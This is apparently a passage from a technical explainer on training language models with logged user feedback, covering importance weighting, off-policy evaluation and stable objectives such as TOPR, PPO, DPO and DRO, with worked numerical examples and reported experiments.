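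With the same number of records, training sets drawn from ten times as many users produced better reward models, so variety among users seems to help in itself. WildReward also predicted whether real users would approve of an answer better than conventional reward models did, on 948 held-out WildChat exchanges. However, the automatic pipeline that labelled its training data also labelled this test, and two of the researchers removed complaints they regarded as personal taste. Removing these complaints made the test cleaner but also closer to what WildReward had learned.

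Peng and colleagues used the reward model WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. In one version, they sampled four answers to each prompt before training and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. In the other, the current Llama model wrote eight new answers to each prompt during training. The fixed pairs raised the average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 58.6, while the new ones raised it to 62.6. Both versions used the same reward model, so its quality can't explain the difference. Peng and colleagues suspect that as Llama changed, the fixed answers stopped resembling what it would write.

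## What goes wrong when the logged answers came from a different model?

A log contains each answer as many times as the old model gave it. If training raises the probability of each logged answer in proportion to its reward, a mediocre answer that appears a thousand times can gain more probability than an excellent one that appears twice.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect in a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The logging policy picks the 1-point item most often (10 times in 55) and the 10-point item least often (once in 55). Uncorrected policy-gradient training on this log converges to probabilities proportional to each item's reward times its logging probability. That product is the same for the 1-point and 10-point items, so the trained policy picks each about 4.5% of the time. It earns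 5.5 points on average, which is no better than choosing at random, and more data from the same logging policy wouldn't help.

### Reweighting the log

The standard correction is to give each record an importance weight. Write $\mu(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the logging policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ leaves the new policy's expected reward on a prompt unchanged:

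$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y).$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from $\mu$, and the log is a sample of exactly those answers. With $n$ records, the estimate is therefore

$$\hat J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

Since $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, its gradient is

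$$\nabla_\theta\hat J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

which is the ordinary policy gradient with each record multiplied by its weight.

Suppose the logging policy answered the question about water with a bare "YES" 20% of the time and with the full sentence 80% of the time. The new policy would give the bare "YES" 90% of the time. The weights are 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for the bare "YES" and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for the sentence. In a log of 100 answers, the 20 bare ones contribute 4.5 each, for a total of 90, and the 80 sentences contribute nothing because their reward is 0. The estimate is 90/100 = 0.9, which is the new policy's true expected reward.

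In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) built a general learning method on this estimate. They call the data "logged bandit feedback" because the log gives the reward only for the option the system chose. Their method requires the system to store the logging propensity $\mu(y\mid x)$ with every answer.

The estimate is unbiased, or right on average over many possible logs, if three conditions hold. The stored probabilities must be correct. The logging policy must have had some chance of producing every answer the new policy could give. And the log must record everything that influenced both the choice of answer and the user's reaction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares a logging propensity to the probability of receiving a treatment in a medical or economic study, where the third condition is a common concern. Suppose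 a product sends paying subscribers to a better model without recording who subscribes, and subscribers complain more readily. The better model's answers will look worse than they are, and importance weights won't correct this bias.

Even an unbiased estimate is reliable only for a policy chosen in advance. Training compares a huge number of policies and keeps one with a high estimate, which is usually high partly because of luck.

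### Why the weights fail for text

An answer's importance weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the new policy makes every token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely than the old one did, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If every token is 5% less likely, the weight is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004. In a log of 50,000 records, one answer with the larger weight and a reward of 1 would add about 0.35 to the estimated average reward, while thousands of answers with the smaller weight would add almost nothing.

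In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below, which helps only if all of them are close to 1. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and each token's ratio is 0.95 or 1.05 with equal chance. The average squared weight is then $1.0025^{200}$, or about 1.6. A common rule of thumb divides the number of records by this figure to get the effective number, so 50,000 records are worth about 30,000. With ratios of 0.8 and 1.2, the average squared weight is about 2,550, and the same 50,000 records are worth about 20. Importance weights can therefore correct a log from a slightly older version of the same model, but hardly one from another company's model.

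The usual remedy is to truncate the weights, replacing $w$ with $\min(w, M)$ for some cap $M$. This reduces variance but adds bias. With a cap of 2, each bare "YES" in the water example has a weight of at most 2, so the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.4. It would be 0.4 for any policy that gives the bare "YES" at least 40% of the time. A low cap therefore hides the difference between a moderate improvement and a large one, but raising the cap lets a few records dominate the estimate.

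Implementations differ in how they treat a record that reaches the cap. Swaminathan and Joachims truncate the weight inside the objective, so the record stops influencing training. Chen and colleagues truncate it in the gradient, so the record still influences training, but only to a limited degree. TOPR, one of the methods in the next section, truncates differently for good and bad answers. Swaminathan and Joachims also penalise each policy according to the variance of its estimated reward. If two policies have the same estimated reward, their method picks the one with the less noisy estimate, which is usually the one closer to the logging policy.

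Another remedy is to multiply fewer ratios. For a sequence of recommendations, Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current one. In *Efficient Offline Learning of Ranking Policies via Top-k Policy Decomposition*, Kishimoto, Narita and colleagues (2026) weight only the top few positions of a ranking and use a reward model for the rest. They prove that this introduces no bias if the logging policy covers every choice of top items and the reward model correctly predicts the differences between rankings with the same top items. The equivalent for text would be to weight each token by its own ratio. This keeps the weights near 1, but it no longer corrects for the possibility that the new model would never have written the preceding words.

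### When the log lacks the old probabilities

YouTube's engineers couldn't store logging propensities because several recommenders fed the same log and the team didn't control all of them. So they added a second output layer to their network and trained it to predict which video the mixture of old recommenders would choose. They trained this layer on every recommended video, including those nobody clicked, because leaving those out would have distorted its probability estimates.

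A chatbot developer who still has the old model can run the logged answers through it and recompute their probabilities, provided the log also records the sampling settings and any hidden instructions. Outsiders can't do this for WildChat because its answers came from closed models. They could instead train a model to imitate the log, as YouTube did, but this is riskier for text. A recommendation is a single choice, so overestimating its probability by 5% makes the weight wrong by about 5%. With the same error on every token of a 200-token answer, the errors multiply and the weight is wrong by a factor of about 17,000.

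Some systems always give their most probable output, as Kreutzer and colleagues point out about commercial translation engines. The logging propensity is then 1 for the translation that users saw and 0 for every other, so the log contains no comparison between translations of the same text. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with some of YouTube's recommenders. They relied on an older argument that a system which picks one item this week and another next week is effectively choosing at random between them. The argument is reasonable as long as nothing else that affects users' reactions changed between the two weeks.

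Chatbots normally sample their answers, but many sampling settings exclude the least likely tokens at each step. Any answer that contains an excluded token has a logging propensity of zero, even though the model assigned that token some probability.

### Answers that nobody saw

Suppose a log contains two answers to a prompt, A with an average reward of 0.4 and B with 0.6. The new policy would give B half the time and a new answer, C, the other half. Reweighting multiplies the rewards in the log, which has none for C. The new policy is worth 0.8 if users would love C (a reward of 1) and 0.3 if they would hate it (a reward of 0). The log is the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the log must return the same estimate in both and be wrong in at least one. Swaminathan and Joachims note that such gaps in coverage can lead to poor policies even with unlimited data.

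A reward model can estimate C's reward from similar answers, but the estimate depends on an assumption about what counts as similar. The only direct remedy is to show C to some users.

Importance weighting also implicitly assigns a reward to C. Missing answers add nothing to the sum, so the method in effect gives them a reward of 0. That is the worst possible reward on a scale from 0 to 1, but the best possible on a scale from −1 to 0, where a policy that avoids every logged answer gets a perfect score. Swaminathan and Joachims identified this failure and recommend rescaling rewards so that they never fall below zero. The advice matters for chat logs because their feedback is mostly negative. A developer who scores complaints as −1 and everything else as 0 would reward the new model for writing anything that the old model never wrote.

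Treating poorly covered answers as bad is called pessimism. In the example, a pessimistic method would choose B every time and collect 0.6. Pessimism helps because estimated rewards for rare answers are noisy, and training that favors high estimates tends to pick answers whose rewards are overestimated. However, a pessimistic method never discovers C, even if C is excellent. Pessimism is therefore most useful when the old model was already good, and it can't produce much improvement when all the well-covered answers are weak.

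### Evidence from YouTube and eBay

Chen and colleagues tested their methods on live YouTube traffic, with a reward based on what users clicked and watched. The model trained continuously on logged events less than a day old.

| Change | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploratory recommendations shown to 5% of users | +0.07% | not given |
| Adding importance weights | no significant change | +0.53% |
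| Adjusting the weights for a page of several videos ("top-K") | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the cap on weights from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | not given |

The effects can't be added up, because most of the changes went into the production system before the next test and altered the data it learned from.

Importance weights clearly changed what the system recommended. The share of candidate videos from outside the most popular ranks nearly tripled, as expected from a method that stops rewarding videos for having been recommended often. The benefit to users is less clear. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise in videos viewed as a sign of more enjoyment, but viewing time didn't change, and in the next test the two measures moved in opposite directions.

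The correction that produced the biggest gain has little relevance to chatbots, which usually show one answer. It stops raising a video's probability once the video is likely to appear somewhere on the page, which makes sense for YouTube because it shows many videos at once. The result for the cap is more relevant. Loosening the cap reduced viewing time by over half a percent, possibly because a few videos that had received high rewards by chance came to dominate training. Chen and colleagues also tried normalising the weights and penalising the KL divergence from the logging policy, and neither improved on the cap.

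Kreutzer and colleagues used a deterministic log of eBay product titles translated from English into Spanish, 69,412 of which users had rated with stars. Half of the rated titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of them again, their ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). The experts also agreed poorly with each other, so stars may be a bad way to judge such titles. The starting model had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, of 28.4. Training on the users' ratings gave 28.2, and so did training on random ratings.

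The implicit signal came from eBay searches. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay searched its English listings and showed translated titles, and the shopper clicked on one. Kreutzer and colleagues assumed that a good translation would use the words in the shopper's query, and rewarded the model for producing them.

| Training | BLEU | Query words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4 | 46.0% |
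| Reproducing the logged translations | 34.4 | 63.2% |
| Reproducing them, plus a reward for query words | 34.5 | 68.1% |

Most of the improvement came from copying eBay's production system, which could translate product titles when the starting model couldn't. The implicit feedback itself added 0.1 BLEU points and about 5 percentage points on the measure closest to the training reward. This feedback helped, unlike the star ratings, but much less than a comparison with the starting model would suggest.

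The method that worked also avoided the off-policy problem. Kreutzer and colleagues could score any translation against a shopper's query, including translations no shopper had seen. The model could therefore generate new translations during training and learn from their scores without importance weights. A scoring rule like this is hard to find for open-ended chat, where a complaint about one answer doesn't automatically indicate how good another would be. Kreutzer and colleagues stress that the training needed no human reference translations, although they used 1,619 translated titles to decide when to stop training the starting model.

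### Which updates are consistent?

Many current methods for training language models use old answers without full importance weights, and they often work. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask when this is justified. They study updates of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\,\omega(y)\,\big(R(y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big],$$

where $\omega$ is a weight and $b$ is a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward. $R$ is either the plain reward or the reward with a KL penalty, $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

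Cao and colleagues call an update consistent if it leaves the best policy unchanged. Consistency is a weaker requirement than unbiasedness, since a consistent update may point in the wrong direction for other policies. Uncorrected training on Chen and colleagues' ten items is inconsistent. If the policy already picks the 10-point item every time, the log still contains positive rewards for the other nine, and training on those records shifts some probability back to them.

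They prove in their first theorem that there are only two ways to be consistent. One is to use importance weights for the whole answer, up to a constant factor, though answers whose reward equals the baseline are exempt. The other is to use a KL penalty with one particular baseline, and this requires no importance weights.

The water example shows how the second way works. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between "YES" and the full sentence, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. The best policy under the penalty gives "YES" a probability of about 0.73. The penalised reward is $1-\log(0.73/0.5)$ for "YES" and $0-\log(0.27/0.5)$ for the sentence, both about 0.62. At the optimum, the penalised reward is the same for every answer, because otherwise moving some probability towards the higher one would improve the policy. With a baseline of 0.62, $R(y)-b$ is therefore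 zero for every answer, and the update vanishes regardless of which model wrote the log. However, because "best" now includes the penalty, this policy still gives the wrong kind of answer 27% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ would reduce that share.

So the KL penalty does more than keep the model near its reference. With logged answers, the choice of baseline also changes the average update as well as the noise, and the wrong baseline leads to the wrong policy. It doesn't affect the average update when a model learns from its own answers.

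A developer can estimate the right baseline by averaging the penalised rewards of several logged answers to the same prompt. User logs normally contain only one answer per prompt, so the average is that answer's own reward, $R(y)-b$ is always zero, and the model learns nothing. A separate network could estimate the baseline instead, but this takes more computation and adds another source of error. The argument also requires that each action fully determines what comes next. That holds within an answer, where each token is added to the text, but not across a conversation, where the user's reply is unpredictable.

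Two further theorems concern how much the log has to cover. With the averaged baseline, the gap between the trained policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the log grows. This requires the log to cover the answers of every policy that training might consider, which is unrealistic for a language model.

Lowering the baseline by a constant relaxes this requirement. A lower baseline increases $R(y)-b$ by the same amount for every logged answer, which adds a pull towards imitating the log, whatever the rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that this amounts to pessimism, meaning that under some conditions the resulting policy has the best worst-case reward across all reward functions that fit the log. The log then needs to cover only one good policy, and the trained policy will do about as well as that one. The required shift shrinks as the log grows, so the pull towards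 imitation weakens.

These two guarantees apply to the policy that minimises the training loss, which training may not find. They also assume the rewards in the log are correct. But they plausibly explain why training on old answers can work without importance weights, and they show what a user log would have to provide. If the logged answers came from a weaker model, the pull towards imitating them may be unwelcome, since it would make Qwen3, for instance, write more like GPT-3.5.

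### Judging a new model from old logs

The weighted average $\hat J$ can also estimate how well a finished model would do with users before any of them see it, which is called off-policy evaluation. The alternative, a live test, exposes users to a model that may be worse.

There are three standard estimators. The first is the importance-weighted average itself. The second, called the direct method, lets the new model write its own answers and scores them with a reward model $\hat r$. (Meta's heart-reaction model served as this kind of evaluator, with results that a later section describes.) The third, the doubly robust estimator, starts from the direct method and uses the log to correct the reward model's errors:

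$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,\hat r(x_i,y)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a reward model scores the bare "YES" 0.8 instead of 1 and the full sentence 0.3 instead of 0. The new policy gives "YES" 90% of the time, so the direct method yields 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The correction from the log of 100 answers is (20 × 4.5 × 0.2 − 80 × 0.125 × 0.3)/100 = 0.15, which brings the estimate to the true value, 0.90. The estimator is unbiased if either the reward model or the logging propensities are right, but it can be biased if both are wrong.

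Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, tested these estimators on language models. They took 500 prompts, each with seven existing answers and a ranking of them, and treated the small model Phi3 as the logging policy. They estimated how often the top choice of other policies, ranging from Phi3 to Llama 3, would match the preferred answer. Plain importance weighting was the least accurate in every version of the test. When the ranking covered more than two answers, the most accurate method was a variant that weights the set of answers shown and ignores their order. In simulations where the reward model had the wrong form, the direct method lost the most accuracy and the doubly robust estimator was less affected.

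This problem was easier than learning from a chat log, because Bhargava and colleagues rescaled each model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the seven answers, so the new policy could never produce an answer that was missing from the log. Their best method also needs several answers per prompt. With only one, the set and the ordered list are the same, and the method reduces to plain importance weighting.

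A larger test shows what can happen when the logging propensities are themselves estimates. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, trained a music recommender on Yambda-5B, a public log of five billion interactions. The reward combined likes with the share of each track that the user played. Listening sessions in the held-out log earned 0.59 on average. These are the estimates for two of the new policies:

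| Policy | Importance weights | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate the log | 1.31 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Trained for reward over the session | 1.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

In the first row, importance weighting estimates that a policy trained to imitate the old system earns more than twice what the old system earned, when it should earn about the same. Matveev and colleagues blame truncated weights and errors in the estimated propensities. Truncation can't cause an overestimate here, because the rewards are never negative and lowering a weight can only lower the total. Errors in the propensities are the more likely cause. The imitating policy started as a copy of the network that estimated the propensities and then trained for longer, so it probably gave the logged tracks higher probabilities, pushing the ratios above 1.

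The doubly robust estimates look more believable, and by that measure importance weights did improve training. The policy trained with them scored 0.631, and the one trained without them scored 0.613. A simpler method that imitated only well-received recommendations scored 0.618. Multiplying up to ten ratios worked a little better than using one (0.631 against 0.625), and using fifteen did not help further. Matveev and colleagues settled on a cap of 0.5. Since they also divide by the sum of the weights, this cap gives most records similar weight and mainly reduces the weight of choices that the new policy has become less likely to make. A cap of 10 gave the same doubly robust score but made the recommender worse at retrieving the tracks in the held-out log.

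No listener heard these recommendations, and the doubly robust estimate depends on the same doubtful propensities and on a feedback model fitted to similar logs. A difference of 0.018 is small compared with the errors from importance weighting on the same data. Developers can at least catch the largest errors with little effort by first evaluating a policy whose reward they already know, such as the logging policy or a close copy. That test is little help in judging a policy that has moved far from the log, where the estimates are least reliable.

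## Which training objectives stay stable on logged data?

Training on a log can ruin a model even when every reward in the log is correct, usually because of how the objective handles answers with negative rewards. Plain policy-gradient training, often called REINFORCE, lowers the probability of a bad answer each time the answer appears in the training data. A model that learns from its own output soon stops producing the bad answer, but a fixed log repeats it in every pass, so training keeps lowering its probability however unlikely it has become.

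### How punishment runs away

Suppose a log contains two answers to the same prompt. Answer A makes up 20% of the records and has a reward of +1. Answer B makes up the other 80% and has a reward of −1. C stands for everything else the model could write, none of which is in the log. The model in training gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95. Without importance weights, REINFORCE tries to maximise

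$$0.2\log\pi(A)-0.8\log\pi(B).$$

The term for B grows without limit as the probability of B approaches zero, while the term for A, the good answer, can't rise above zero because a probability can't exceed 1. If the probability of A fell to 0.001 and that of B to 0.000001, the objective would rise from about 1.65 to about 9.67, even though the good answer had become ten times less likely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) identifies the unbounded term as the reason REINFORCE eventually degenerates on old data.

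The problem is visible after a single update. A model gives each option a raw score, or logit, and turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If each whole answer counts as one option, the gradient for the logit of answer $k$ is

$$g_k=\mu_k r_k-\pi_k\sum_j\mu_j r_j,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the answer's share of the log and the sum is the average reward in the log, here −0.6. The gradients are +0.206 for A, −0.776 for B and +0.570 for C. So C gains the most, although no user ever saw it. The logit of A rises too, but by less than that of C, so the good answer becomes less likely.

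C gains probability because the average reward is negative, as it usually is in chat logs, where complaints far outnumber approvals. C includes repeated words, broken formatting and every other string that nobody has yet complained about, so its gain does not mean that the model has found a sensible alternative.

### Collapse on logged code

In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of training long enough to see it fail. They took 8,321 Python programs that people had submitted to 609 programming problems from CodeNet, a public collection that records whether each program passed its tests. The reward ranged from +1 for passing to −1 for code that did not compile. They trained six code models on these programs for ten epochs (passes through the data), without having the models generate any code and without importance weights or a KL penalty.

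The table shows the share of simple Python problems from the MBPP benchmark that each model solved on the first attempt, after training at its best learning rate.

| Model | Before training | Best score | Epoch of best score | After ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0% | 48% | 4 | 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13% | 54% | 2 | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 64% | 79% | 1 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56% | 57% | 5 | 57% |
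| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3% | 34% | 4 | 11% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0% | 9% | 1 | 0% |

Five of the six models improved and then lost most or all of their gains. The sixth, DeepSeek 1.3B, did not collapse at a much lower learning rate, but it barely improved, and at a higher rate it collapsed too. The best stopping point ranged from the first epoch to the fourth.

Much of Qwen 0.5B's jump from 0% to 48% probably came from learning the expected format. The model started at zero because it continued the problem statement with stray text instead of writing a program. An earlier study from the same group, *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026), measured the same model at 36%, presumably with a different prompt, and training on CodeNet raised it to only 39%.

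Anand and colleagues ruled out noisy rewards as the cause of the collapse. They had put at least one correct and one incorrect program in every group of four, and the variance of the advantages stayed constant throughout. But the variance of the log-probabilities that the models assigned to the logged tokens stayed below 0.12 only in runs with very low learning rates, and rose above 3,000 in two runs that collapsed to zero. They also tracked the gap between the logit of the model's most likely token and that of the logged token. The gap began near zero, so these human-written programs were close to what the models would have generated. It then widened, usually faster for incorrect programs than for correct ones.

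An unbounded negative term would produce this pattern, although the experiments don't isolate it as the cause. Anand and colleagues suggest monitoring the variance and the gap, and stopping training when they rise. This is appealing for user logs because it requires no labelled test set. But both measures also rose while the models were improving, so it isn't clear at what point a developer should stop.

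### Limiting the punishment

The simplest way to prevent the collapse is to delete the penalized answers and train the model to imitate the rest. This supervised training is stable because its objective is bounded. However, it discards the information in the penalized answers, which is most of the evidence in a log of complaints.

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method that Le Roux and colleagues propose, keeps the bad answers but reduces their influence as they become less likely:

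$$\nabla J_{\text{TOPR}}=\sum_{y:\,r\ge 0}\mu(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\;+\sum_{y:\,r<0}\mu(y)\,\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},1\Big)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

Good answers get the full supervised update, regardless of how likely the new model is to produce them. Updates on bad answers are scaled by an importance weight capped at 1. In the example, the weight on B is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, and the logit gradients become about +0.198 for A, −0.046 for B and −0.152 for C, so probability now moves from the unlogged answers to A.

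Other objectives differ mainly in the weights they give to A and B. The table below shows the probabilities after one step of size 1 along each gradient.

| Objective | Weight on A | Weight on B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the step) | | | 1.00% | 4.00% | 95.00% |
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 0.72% | 1.08% | 98.21% |
| Supervised training on positives | 1 | 0 | 1.46% | 4.74% | 93.81% |
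| Truncated importance weights | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.98% | 3.75% | 95.27% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0 | 1.02% | 4.03% | 94.95% |
| TOPR | 1 | 0.05 | 1.41% | 4.41% | 94.19% |

B rises slightly under TOPR because it receives some of the probability taken from C. This eventually corrects itself because the weight on B grows as B becomes more likely. Truncated importance weights, which apply the cap to both good and bad answers, barely change the model. They make A slightly rarer, because an unlogged answer counts as a reward of 0 and the current policy's estimated average is −0.03. A good answer that the model seldom writes can stay rare for a long time under these weights.

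Le Roux and colleagues prove that the TOPR objective has an upper bound. The term for bad answers is at most zero, which it reaches when those answers have zero probability, and the term for good answers is limited because probabilities can't exceed 1. The bound holds only if the weight on bad answers can fall to zero, since any positive minimum makes the objective unbounded.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for RLHF, limits updates in another way. It optimises

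$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\min\big(w\,r,\;\mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,r\big)\Big],$$

where $w$ is the importance weight and "clip" forces it into a narrow band, from 0.8 to 1.2 if $\epsilon=0.2$. Once a good answer is 20% more likely than under the logging policy, or a bad one 20% less likely, it stops influencing training. B is already far below the band, so PPO ignores it. This works well when fresh answers arrive after every few updates, but on a fixed log most records soon fall silent.

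Clipping doesn't guarantee that the new model stays close to the old one. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues point out in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) that clipping has no effect on the first update, when the two models are identical. A large first step can move the new model well outside the clipping range, and clipping then removes the gradient that might have brought it back.

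Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, argue that clipping discards the signal from the most off-policy samples. They also prove that if a method weights each token by its own ratio $w_t$, instead of using full importance weights, the error in an answer's gradient has a bound proportional to $e^{D}-1$, where $D=\sum_t|\log w_t|$. For a 200-token answer, this factor is about 6 if every ratio is off by 1% and about 17,000 if every ratio is off by 5%. These are worst cases, but they suggest why training that is stable on data from an hour ago may fail on data from last year.

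DPO takes a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same prompt and maximises

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\mu(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\mu(y^-)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The DPO objective can never exceed zero, so it is bounded above. But it depends only on the probability of A relative to B. If A fell from 0.01 to 0.005 and B from 0.04 to 0.002, the objective would clearly improve, even though C grew to 0.993. A bounded objective can therefore still push probability towards answers that nobody has judged.

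### Tests on maths problems

Most tests of these objectives use mathematics or code, where a program can check every answer. These tests provide evidence about optimisation stability, but they can't show that user reactions are a sound reward. A stable objective will fit a misleading reward as readily as a good one. If the labels favoured compliance with dangerous requests, like those that Peng and colleagues had to correct, training would converge on a model that complies.

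In the main experiment, Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A correct final answer earned +1 and anything else −1. They then used each method to train the model for one pass through these solutions, with no KL penalty and no early stopping. With REINFORCE, the model improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions lacked the phrase meant to introduce the final answer. PPO made little progress. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR, which also taught the model to stop producing badly formatted solutions.

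Training only on correct solutions was stable but produced a clearly less accurate model than TOPR did. Including incorrect solutions helped most on problems the model rarely solved. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, TOPR nearly doubled the share the model solved on the first attempt.

The case against the older methods is weaker than this ranking suggests. Ordinary importance weights, which have no cap, performed as well as TOPR in the default setting. Two features of that setting helped. It used gradient clipping, a routine safeguard that shrinks any update above a certain size, and only about a third of the logged solutions were wrong. Le Roux and colleagues then raised the limit on update size from 1 to 100 and the share of wrong solutions to 60%. TOPR still improved on the starting model, but ordinary weights made it worse, raising the share of malformed solutions from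 12% to 31%. So the cap matters most when nothing else restrains the updates and failures dominate the data, as they normally do in a log of complaints.

Truncated weights reached a slightly higher best accuracy than TOPR, but they failed when correct solutions were scarce. Training then lowered the probability of nearly everything in the log, including the correct solutions, whose weights became too small for training to raise their probability again. TOPR recovered because it gives correct solutions full weight, however low their probability.

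All these logs came from the model that was about to be trained. Le Roux and colleagues leave logs from other models to future work and expect numerical difficulties. The difficulty is probably that TOPR's weights on complaints would become tiny. If Qwen3 assigns every token of a 200-token answer by GPT-4 a probability just 5% lower than GPT-4 did, TOPR's weight on a complaint about that answer is about 0.00004. TOPR would in effect ignore the complaints and imitate the few answers that drew praise. It is reasonable to ignore complaints about answers the model would never give, but that would leave little to learn from.

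### What a baseline does to old data

Le Roux and colleagues work out how a baseline $c$ changes what a model learns from logged answers. They show that REINFORCE with a baseline minimises

$$L=\text{constant}+R^{+}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{+}\|\pi)-R^{-}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{-}\|\pi)-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi).$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ is the distribution of rewarded answers in the log, weighted by their rewards, and $R^{+}$ is their total reward. $\mu^{-}$ and $R^{-}$ are the corresponding quantities for punished answers. The loss pulls the model towards the rewarded answers and pushes it away from the punished ones, and only the push has no limit. In the last term, a negative baseline pulls the model towards everything in the log, good or bad, and a positive one pushes it away. Cao and colleagues interpret the pull from a negative baseline as pessimism.

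With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of −1 gives every failure a reward of zero, which amounts to deleting it. REINFORCE is only guaranteed to be stable at that point, where it has become supervised training. TOPR can use other baselines safely, and they then serve to set the balance between success and failure. If a share $p$ of the log is positive, the effective share after subtracting $c$ is

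$$\tilde p=\frac{p\,(1-c)}{1+(1-2p)\,c}.$$

If half the answers are correct and $c=0.8$, each success counts as 0.2 and each failure as −1.8, so the effective share is 10%.

On GSM8K, accuracy peaked when the effective share of correct solutions was 10–20% and fell markedly above 50%, whether the actual share in the log was 10% or 50%. On MATH, where the actual share was 10%, accuracy peaked in the same range. The common practice of using the average reward as the baseline makes the effective share exactly 50% for any log, which is well above that range. Choosing the data worked slightly better than changing the baseline. Over several rounds of training on GSM8K, Le Roux and colleagues kept one correct solution per problem and filled the remaining places with failures. Accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they sampled solutions at random.

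The 10–20% figure should not be applied to user feedback. In maths, a solution marked wrong is reliably wrong, and the model has just written it, so it shows an error the model tends to make. A complaint in a chat log may be unfair, or may concern a mistake that only the older model would make.

### Giving every answer a target

Another family of methods replaces "more" and "less" with a definite amount. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

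$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V(x),\qquad V(x)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

The right-hand side is a target for each answer, and training can minimise the squared distance from it:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right].$$

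In the earlier example about water, $V$ is the baseline of 0.62. The full sentence, with a reward of 0, has a target log-ratio of −0.62, so training lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.27. Below 0.27 the loss rises again, so training raises the probability back up instead of driving a punished answer towards zero. The gradient of this loss is the policy gradient with a penalised reward and $V$ as the baseline. Cao and colleagues proved that this update is consistent without importance weights.

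$V$ is hard to find because it is an average over all the answers the reference model could give, and a log usually has one answer per prompt. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) designed Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), an early method for logs of single answers with a thumbs up or down. DRO trains a second network to predict $V$ from the prompt. They prove that the pair of networks has one best solution, provided that the log covers the same answers as the reference model.

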